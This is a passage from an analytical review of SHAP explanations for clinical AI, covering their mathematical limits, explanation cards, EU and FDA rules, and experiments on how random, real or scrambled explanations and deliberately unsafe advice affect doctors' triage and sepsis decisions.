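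A one-feature example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models use only age, and both predict 40% at 43 and 45% on average over the reference group. The SHAP value for age is then −5 points in both. But around age 43, one model's prediction rises by a point a year while the other's falls by a point a year. Both can still average 45% because their predictions can differ at other ages. The SHAP value depends only on the prediction at 43 and the average, so you can't tell from it whether the prediction rises or falls with age around 43.

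Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any SHAP value and any local behaviour, provided that the possible models include sufficiently varied piecewise linear functions, as is the case for ordinary neural networks. Any rule that guesses from the SHAP value whether a prediction rises or falls with age has a rising model and a falling model that it handles worst. Its chances of being right for those two models add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin flip.

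This is a worst-case result, and SHAP might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of one-feature curves, they proved that the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the features the output was most sensitive to. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data. These experiments didn't use clinical prediction models or tree ensembles,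 so we can't assume that SHAP does equally badly on hospital models.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, on the grounds that a simple sum obviously can't describe a very complex function. That understates the theorem's significance, given the result for simple curves. The paper also says that attribution can fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes giving the whole group a single score. For example, a chart could have one bar for blood pressure instead of separate bars for its upper and lower readings.

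The impossibility results still allow several ways to learn how a prediction responds to each feature. SHAP values show this if the developers restrict the model in advance, for example by making it linear. For extremely small changes in a feature, the slope of a smooth model is reliable, although SHAP still isn't.

The most useful option is to run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output can't change too abruptly. By their formula, five runs detect this more than 90% of the time for one feature, but ten features that may change together require about 20,000. The doctor's question about age is much easier to answer. The software can compute the patient's prediction at every age from 43 to 53, which takes 11 predictions and gives an exact answer for the model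 in use, without SHAP.

### The explanation card

Günther and colleagues propose putting this kind of check next to the SHAP values, on an "explanation card". The company that supplies the model would produce the card, since it has the access and expertise to test what a reader can safely conclude. Software could fill in most of the text from a template.

To make a card, the software finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and lists the range of each feature among them. It then draws a dependence plot for each feature, using only these patients, and fits a line through the dots.

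It also adds two dotted lines that form an envelope around the plot. For every patient in the region, the software varies the feature across the region's range while keeping that patient's other features fixed. It shifts each curve to pass through that patient's own dot. The upper dotted line is the highest of these curves at each point, and the lower one is the lowest.

The plot roughly shows how predictions change with the feature if the envelope is narrow, but the doctor shouldn't use it for this if the envelope is wide. For the invented model with age and angina, the envelope at age 53 would run from −11 to +11.5 points, because the same ten years raise some patients' predictions by 20 points and lower others' by 10.

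The boosted model produced a narrow envelope for one patient and a wide one for the patient whose prediction fell with age. A hospital therefore can't check the plots once for the whole model and then trust them for every patient.

The card also has weaknesses. In one published example, the region around a patient classified as sick, with a score of 0.565, includes men aged 29 to 62, with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl and maximum heart rates from 120 to 202. Few doctors would call all of them similar. With a small dataset, 50 neighbours can be a very mixed group, but using fewer would leave less evidence in the plot. The paper also doesn't define how wide an envelope is too wide, so the supplier or the doctor has to decide.

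The card also describes one fixed model, so it doesn't cover the changes that retraining can cause. For a question about this patient at 53, the patient's own prediction curve is more direct than an envelope around 50 people's curves. Günther and colleagues drew such a curve to demonstrate that the plot was misleading, and it might be the best thing to show the doctor.

The researchers also made a card for people refused a loan, which may be easier to use than the SHAP card. It describes a change that would reverse the decision, such as increasing savings to a certain amount, and lists what else must stay the same for this to work. They acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical and hope that someone will develop a simpler one. They leave to future work whether the cards reduce misinterpretation, and because neither card has been tested with users, the case for giving doctors the SHAP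 card is so far only mathematical.

### Explanation duties in the European Union

Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand the output and use it properly. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a doctor or hospital. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, the information deployers need to interpret the output. Article 13 doesn't require SHAP or any other particular method, and European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that most companies are likely to follow.

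Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the medical device rules

If a program that diagnoses heart disease is high-risk, it is probably through the medical device rules, so the later date would apply. Even then, Article 13 may not apply in full, because the amendment allows the European Commission to limit it for products covered by other safety laws that already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. Systems on the market before the requirements start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,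 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision, such as patients, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes software for emergency patient triage but not diagnostic software in general. The 43-year-old therefore probably couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

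Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes the Act more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. This seems right for only some medical systems. Ankolekar also points out that neither the Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The GDPR's safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a patient may have a weaker claim to an explanation when a doctor makes the final decision.

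The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what a patient could claim before then.

### Independent review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains when the agency does not regulate software for health professionals as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, it must support a professional's decision instead of directing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

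For this last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient, and present the most important information first to avoid overloading the user. The FDA considers it helpful for professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but doesn't ask for each feature's contribution. A SHAP chart would supply little of what the FDA recommends. If the doctor can't tell from the chart how the prediction depends on age, the chart is also a poor basis for independent review.

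The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It considers this worse in urgent situations, where professionals have less time to weigh other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the criterion of independent review, however good its explanations are.

In the guidance's heart disease example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. If the software instead predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would continue to oversee it as a device.

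The model in Günther and colleagues' example also uses measurements from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Whether the model counts as a device under the guidance might depend on where the measurements come from. Software that analyses the recording itself is a device, but findings that a professional has already written in a report can count as ordinary medical information.

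## Intensive care triage with randomly generated explanations

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the Medical University of Vienna on whether doctors follow an AI system's advice more closely when it comes with an explanation. The researchers filled the explanations with random values. For some patients the doctors saw only the AI's estimate, so this experiment, unlike the one in Seattle, could separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the estimate.

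### Fifty-nine patients in four hours

The participants were 32 doctors from the university's department of anaesthesia and intensive care, 21 of them still in specialist training. Each worked alone through the anonymised paper records of the same 59 patients, in random order. The patients were real, critically ill people on an ordinary ward. The doctors had four hours, and half finished within three hours, at about three minutes a patient.

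For each patient, the doctor:

1. estimated the chance of survival if the patient went to intensive care
2. saw the AI's estimate and gave a second one
3. chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce

The researchers prepared a single set of estimates in advance, using a formula based on the 4C score, a points system for predicting death in people admitted to hospital with COVID-19. The doctors believed that the estimates came from two independent AI systems built with the latest machine learning, only one of which was available for each patient. The two supposed systems differed only in whether a dot chart appeared beside the estimate. The chart ranked the supposedly most influential factors, but some of them were fictional and all the values were random. Doctors were randomly shown one of the two versions for each patient, so each doctor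 saw the chart about half the time.

The doctors seem to have believed that the disguised medical score was a machine learning model. When the researchers asked afterwards what had influenced their ratings, the doctors gave medical scores an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the supposed model 5.7.

### Weight of advice

Laxar and colleagues measured the AI's influence by the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person moves:

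$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor first gives a patient a 40% chance of survival, the AI's estimate is 70%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The doctor has moved 10 points across a 30-point gap, so the weight of advice is one third. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 40% and 1 if the doctor had moved to 70%.

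The researchers set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A doctor who lowered an estimate from 40% to 35% in response to the advice of 70% would therefore count as having ignored it. They also excluded 72 of the 1,888 evaluations because the first estimate already matched the advice, so the formula would have divided by zero.

The measure can exaggerate small changes. A doctor who moves from 68% to 70% scores 1, three times the score of the doctor who moved ten points.

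The median weight of advice in Vienna was 0.33, but in 30% of evaluations the doctor didn't move towards the advice at all, and the median for the rest was 0.5. The doctors mostly seem to have either dismissed the advice or moved about halfway towards it. Palfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that British general practitioners using a cancer risk algorithm kept their own estimate 29% of the time, much as in Vienna, but adopted the algorithm's estimate outright another 27% of the time.

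### Higher recalled trust, no more influence

| | Estimate alone | Estimate with random chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.115 |
| Median recalled trust, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 0.007 |

The advice had slightly less influence with the chart than without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Laxar and colleagues had expected the chart to increase the advice's influence. They chose the number of participants to detect a difference of 0.2, which is six points when the doctor and the AI start 30 points apart, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

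The typical doctor ended up 4 points closer to the advice, and a shift that small can matter in triage. In the researchers' statistical model, a patient whose final rating was about 51% had an even chance of admission, and each further point raised the odds by 16%. Four more points would raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

The doctors gave the AI's advice about the same weight throughout, although the researchers had also expected them to rely on it more as they tired. They sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last.

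The trust result is much less reliable than it looks in the table. The researchers didn't ask about each system separately until February 2023, 8 to 14 months after the sessions. Only the doctors who still remembered gave ratings, and the paper doesn't report how many did. At the end of their sessions, the doctors had rated their trust in the software overall at a median of 4, but the later overall figure was 5.5. Either the doctors came to remember the software more favourably, or those who remembered it were the ones who had trusted it more. Someone with only a faint memory of two systems might also assume they had preferred the one with an explanation. The ratings are therefore good evidence of how doctors remembered the systems, but weaker evidence of what they felt while looking at the chart.

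In Vienna, doctors who reported more trust in the software at the end of the session had also given its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56). If they had trusted the system with the chart far more during the session, they would probably have followed its advice at least somewhat more.

Laxar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the chart had no effect. Some doctors questioned factors in it, which may have made them sceptical of the AI's advice, and the time limit left them little chance to study the chart. The chart may also have drawn some doctors towards the advice and put others off, so that the effects cancelled out. If so, a real SHAP chart, with fewer absurd factors, might have increased the AI's influence. The experiment can't show this, because no doctor saw a real chart.

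It is also not obvious how a sensible doctor should have responded to the chart. A doctor who took it literally had a reason to follow the advice less, because the system seemed to rely on irrelevant factors. But the chart misdescribed the formula behind the estimate, so the best response was to ignore the chart and judge the estimate on its merits. On average the doctors came close to doing this, but they remembered the system with the chart as more trustworthy.

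Laxar and colleagues did not report whether the doctors' second estimates were closer than their first to what happened to the patients, so it is unknown whether the advice made the doctors more accurate.

### When explained advice had more influence

A year earlier, an Italian team had found almost the reverse. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) reported that an explanation changed people's estimates but not their stated trust. They recruited health workers online, gave them two patients' medical histories and asked them to estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future. The participants then saw only the AI's prediction for one patient, and a prediction with an explanation for the other.

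The explanation came from a different method than SHAP, though both remove information and check how the model's output changes. The explanation coloured the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, marked absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing.

| | Vienna triage | Heart attack estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 hospital doctors | 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors |
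| Patients per participant | 59 | 2 |
| Advice | A probability of survival | Always that a heart attack would happen |
| Explanation | Random values, some fictional factors | Diagnoses that influenced the model |
| Weight of advice, unexplained | 0.35 | 0 |
| Weight of advice, explained | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stated trust | Higher with the chart, as recalled months later | No significant difference |

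The median shift towards the estimate was the same in both experiments when the estimate came with an explanation. Without one, the Vienna doctors moved about a third of the way towards the estimate, while at least half of the online participants didn't move at all.

The form of the advice probably accounts for much of this. A doctor who puts the risk at 40% can easily average that with an AI's estimate of 70%. The online participants instead saw a prediction that the patient would have a heart attack, with no probability attached, which Panigutti and colleagues entered into the formula as 100%. A nurse who thought the chance was 40% had little reason to move towards such an extreme claim without knowing the reasons for it, and more than half of the participants asked for an explanation. One doctor also wanted "a numeric assessment of how likely" the heart attack was. Neither experiment varied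 the form of the advice, so this remains a guess.

Inexperience is a less likely reason, because participants who were less familiar with the task gave the unexplained prediction more weight. We would therefore expect a group with few doctors to follow it readily.

The content of the explanations also differed. The online participants may have changed their estimates because the coloured dots helped them notice a diagnosis they had overlooked, which would be a good reason. The random chart in Vienna could not have helped anyone in that way. But Panigutti and colleagues did not test a meaningless explanation, so they can't distinguish the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation.

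Judging by their comments, the participants probably didn't learn much. Most were dissatisfied with the explanation, and one doctor complained that "Decision-making became more of a lengthy and arduous process." Panigutti and colleagues note that people moved towards the advice anyway, and suggest this might be automation bias. That is possible, but the researchers had chosen only patients for whom the prediction was right, so moving towards the advice improved the estimates and nobody could have followed a wrong prediction.

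The result may also be inflated because Panigutti and colleagues ignored whether participants' estimates moved toward or away from the prediction. Someone who started at 60% and dropped to 50% after seeing the prediction would score 0.25 in their study and 0 in Vienna. With only 28 participants, a few such cases could change the result, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

### Ratings and decisions with a real SHAP chart

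In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed a real SHAP chart to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician chose treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had no AI advice for one patient, a written recommendation for another, the recommendation plus a SHAP chart for a third, and a chart of alternative treatments for the fourth.

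The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw the text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their decisions hardly changed. They made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time in every version with advice and 33% of the time when they hadn't seen the advice, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each version.

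This fits the Vienna pattern, but the experiment was small, and the SHAP chart always came after the text, so growing familiarity with the system could have raised the ratings. The researchers had also picked cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from usual practice, where clinicians may be hard to persuade. Half of the participants tended to accept parts of the advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but not the drug to raise blood pressure, and a count of full agreement doesn't include that kind of influence.

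The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group. The SHAP chart showed why a patient belonged to a group. It didn't show why the treatment suited that group, though many clinicians would have assumed it did. One clinician wondered why a low reading on a kidney test should lead to fluids instead of a blood pressure drug, a question the chart couldn't answer, and in the end went against the AI.

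General information about an algorithm can have a similar effect to an explanation of a single prediction. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Palfi (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. Seeing an algorithm's risk estimate brought the doctors' referral decisions closer to national guidance. Information about the algorithm made them more positive towards it but had no discernible effect on their decisions.

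The evidence is mixed on whether explanations raise clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Results outside the review also conflict. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that three kinds of explanation all raised clinicians' trust in a model and their sense of understanding it, while *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in either.

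One study in the review, by Naiseh and others, looked at chemotherapy prescriptions. The 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

Doctors in Vienna gave 7 out of 10 to a system whose explanations were random, so a high rating for a SHAP report means little unless the same doctors would rate a report with the wrong features lower. Some developers nevertheless treat stated trust as proof of quality. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust" in a heart-rhythm model. The paper calls the survey results "a strong validation" of its approach, though it adds that they are not prospective clinical validation.

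### Why a meaningless chart might persuade

Researchers call an explanation placebic if it looks like a reason but contains no information, as in "this patient's risk is high because the model calculated a high risk". Panigutti and colleagues cite a 2019 study of placebic explanations by Eiband and others as part of the evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. The Vienna chart was nearly placebic, but it listed fictional factors that an attentive doctor could object to.

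The Vienna experiment did not test why the chart left a good impression. The most useful evidence on this comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists use either SHAP or an additive model with its own charts. The researchers planted faults in a dataset about people's incomes. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Eleven participants worked through questions designed to expose six such problems. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

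One participant using the additive model saw the jump at 38 in the chart and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The jump reflected a fault in the data, but the participant took it as a real finding about income. Another participant trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart for a single prediction represented, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many mistook it for the model's prediction. These figures cover both tools. People who used SHAP read their charts less accurately than those who used the additive model, and found the work more demanding.

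For about half of the survey participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. This design comes closer to testing SHAP's content than the Vienna experiment did, because it compares real charts with wrong ones.

People who saw the wrong charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content made some difference. But they were about as confident in the explanations as people who saw the real charts, and no less willing to deploy the model. They were also no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. One participant interpreted a scrambled SHAP chart as showing that education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white led to a high income, and said this "makes actual sense".

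A doctor could easily do the same, since almost any abnormal reading can be connected to a critically ill patient's chances of survival. The doctor would supply the reasoning but might credit it to the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews by Naiseh and others in which some clinicians skipped the explanations and others used them mainly to confirm what they already thought, so a wrong chart could reassure either group.

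Presentation may contribute too. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP charts with simpler charts and text, and found that format often mattered more than content. The chest X-ray experiments described below showed that written explanations can also be persuasive.

Unlike the data scientists, who were mostly judging a subject outside their expertise, doctors know medicine, and some in Vienna did object to factors that made no sense. This knowledge protects them more against absurd charts than against plausible wrong ones. Understanding the method seems to help with the plausible ones. In the survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately, and both experience and accuracy were associated with lower ratings of the model's readiness for use. The link with experience was modest, and Kaur and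 colleagues had not planned this analysis, so this is only weak evidence that training would make doctors more critical.

A better test would show doctors the same predictions, some of them wrong, with no explanation, with the real SHAP chart and with a scrambled one. If the real and scrambled charts affected doctors' decisions in the same way, the content of the SHAP values could not be what was helping them. One of the later experiments, on insulin dosing, included shuffled explanations.

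## Sepsis prescribing with safe and unsafe AI advice

Research teams in London and Pittsburgh have tested AI advice on treating sepsis, where a badly wrong dose can kill. Doctors have to decide, often every few hours, how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Both help restore blood flow to the organs, but Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that surplus fluid can build up in the lungs and that vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

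The 2026 international guidelines suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kg. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* reports that the guideline panel could not recommend either a generous or a sparing approach after that. The review *Sepsis* cites two trials of restrictive fluid treatment, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, and neither found a significant difference in deaths.

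Experienced doctors differ widely in how they treat complex sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) offered US intensive care physicians 14 to 16 treatments for each of six difficult patients. Between them, physicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. A doctor who gets an unusual recommendation from an AI system can't look up the right answer, so an explanation could be especially valuable if it helped the doctor tell a good but unfamiliar treatment from a dangerous one.

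### Eighty-six doctors and five features

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each prescribed an hourly dose of fluid and of vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The experiment drew on 24 real patients' records and had four conditions:

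- the patient's data alone
- the data plus the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients
- the data plus the AI's recommended doses
- the data plus the AI's recommended doses and an explanation

The doses came from the AI Clinician, a program that learned from the records of 17,083 patients which treatments tended to precede survival. It recommends doses for groups of similar patients, as does the version that Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt for their 2023 experiment with SHAP charts.

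The explanation in the London study listed the five features on which the patient came closest to their group's average, rather than SHAP values, on the reasoning that the group's recommendation suits a typical member best. Such a list is a poor guide to why the program chose the group. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 37.0°C and a lactate of 5. The average temperature is 37.0°C in both group A and group B, while the average lactate is 6 in A and 2 in B. The program puts the patient in A because of lactate alone, but temperature comes first on the list because it matches the group's average exactly. SHAP with independent filling would give temperature a value of zero, since it has no effect on the choice between these groups.

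Nagendran and colleagues compared the doses that different doctors prescribed for the same patient. The table shows the average difference from the doses of doctors who saw only the patient's data. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Extra information | Fluid, ml per hour | p-value | Vasopressor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
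| AI doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The averages ignore whether doses went up or down, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to all of them. That is probably why the 70 ml difference when doctors saw other doctors' doses was not statistically significant.

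Doctors spent 83 seconds per patient when they saw the explanation, about as long as with the patient's data alone and only four seconds longer than with the unexplained advice, so they may have barely read it. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that the explanation was too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible, which is unsurprising because the list can rank an ordinary temperature first.

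### Usefulness ratings and prescriptions

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave them an average of 1.97 and doctors in training 2.22. These ratings did not correlate with how close a doctor's prescriptions came to the AI's doses when the advice included an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

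A doctor's rating of an explanation can't replace a measurement of what doctors do, but closeness to the AI's dose doesn't measure usefulness either. A doctor who used the explanation to recognise a bad recommendation would call it useful and end up further from the AI's dose. One who used it to accept a good recommendation would also call it useful but end up closer. Both ratings could be accurate, and together they would show no correlation between usefulness and closeness to the AI's dose.

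Ratings of the advice as a whole seem more informative. In the 2023 SHAP study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that the 12 clinicians who selectively adopted parts of the recommendations rated their usefulness 4.6 out of 7, while the other clinicians rated it 2.8. But the SHAP chart raised ratings and hardly changed decisions, so a developer who relied on ratings would have overestimated its effect on decisions.

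The London experiment could not show whether the explanation helped doctors reject bad advice, because nobody had established which of the AI's doses were bad. In its next experiment, the same team used advice it had designed to be dangerous.

### How the researchers built unsafe advice

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, had already defined four hazards in treating sepsis:

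- giving no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins, a rough sign of too little fluid
- giving more than 240 ml of fluid an hour to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already retained more than 10 litres and has high pressure in those veins

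Doctors in the hospital records had often made such decisions, giving little or no treatment 54% of the time when a patient's average arterial pressure was below 55, well under the usual target of about 65. Festor and colleagues used SHAP to find out which kinds of patient received the supposedly unsafe treatment, rather than to explain advice to a doctor. Less severely ill patients were more likely to go untreated, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have knowingly tolerated low pressure in them. Some decisions that count as unsafe under the rules may therefore have been sensible.

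The researchers avoided most of this ambiguity in the new experiment by making the doses extreme. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. In a pilot of the cases, other intensive care doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

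Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the AI's advice on a large screen and could change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, including the first, and two were unsafe. The AI was fictitious, but the researchers told the doctors that it had performed well on past patients' records.

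Four explanations appeared on the screen at once:

- a written statement of how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death in the short term
- the five most important features
- the three past patients who had most influenced the AI

The feature list is the explanation most like a SHAP chart, but the researchers describe it only as feature importance. The AI did not exist, so none of the explanations could accurately describe a real calculation.

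The doctors also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked a senior colleague about 92% of the unsafe ones. Only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion, so the paper's abstract exaggerates the contrast when it compares 92% with 29% instead of 83% with 29%.

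This is reassuring about extreme doses, though about 13 unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead, and for about six of those the doctor didn't ask for help either. Doctors could also reject a lot of good advice. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the same rates, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. They would probably come to trust such a reliable system more, and then they might miss more of the unsafe advice.

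In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. After this, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

### Moving towards advice that doctors reject

The doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials (38 doctors with six patients each). After unsafe advice, the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations in the weight of advice, the measure the Vienna researchers used.

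Bad advice can therefore affect doses even when doctors would usually stop it from being carried out. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.18. This would count as a successful rejection in the experiment because the doctor would stop a machine from giving 0.60, even though the final dose is nearly double the planned one.

Festor and colleagues found that the doctors who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected the dose. In one scenario, the unsafe advice clearly influenced the doctors as a group but had no apparent effect among those who hadn't asked for help. A hospital that relied on second opinions would need a senior doctor to be available. Junior doctors asked for help 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%.

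### Where the doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where doctors looked in the simulated room. The paper reports on 19 of the 38 doctors from the first paper, those whose eye movements the glasses could track reliably. Because both papers describe the same experiment, the second does not independently confirm the first.

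Doctors made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, the chart, the monitor or the mannequin when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

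The paper's figures are less conclusive than that. Fixations on an explanation averaged 75 with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice, a rise of about a quarter. These appear to be averages for each of the four explanations. If so, the explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations on the screen. The paper acknowledges that 19 doctors were too few to detect such a difference reliably, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that doctors ignored the explanations.

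Fixations are also an imperfect measure of how much doctors use an explanation. A doctor can take in a bar chart at a glance but needs many fixations to read three patient histories. The doctors rated the explanations highly this time, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. A doctor might well look longest at the explanation they find most confusing.

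A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor who studied them carefully could at most have noticed that they fitted the unsafe dose badly. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, and list it as a limitation. Every doctor also saw the explanations every time, so nobody knows whether, without them, doctors would have stopped more or less than 83% of the unsafe advice.

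### Three kinds of advice for 228 US physicians

The largest experiment in the series is the one by Sivaraman and colleagues on difficult sepsis cases, which ran in late 2025. Its 228 participants were critical care physicians in the United States, most of them at academic hospitals. (The London simulation's 228 trials are an unrelated figure that happens to be the same.)

The advice came from a newer model, which found the 100 past patients most similar to each patient, compared death rates between those given different treatments, and ranked the treatments. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly less so in some kinds of complex case. The researchers deliberately chose six complex cases for the experiment. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the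 researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

Each physician judged four to six of the cases and received no advice on one of them. For the rest, the AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three options to consider, or listed one to three options to avoid, depending on the physician's randomly assigned group.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
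|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' independent judgement. Physicians rated the three versions about equally usable, despite the difference in performance.

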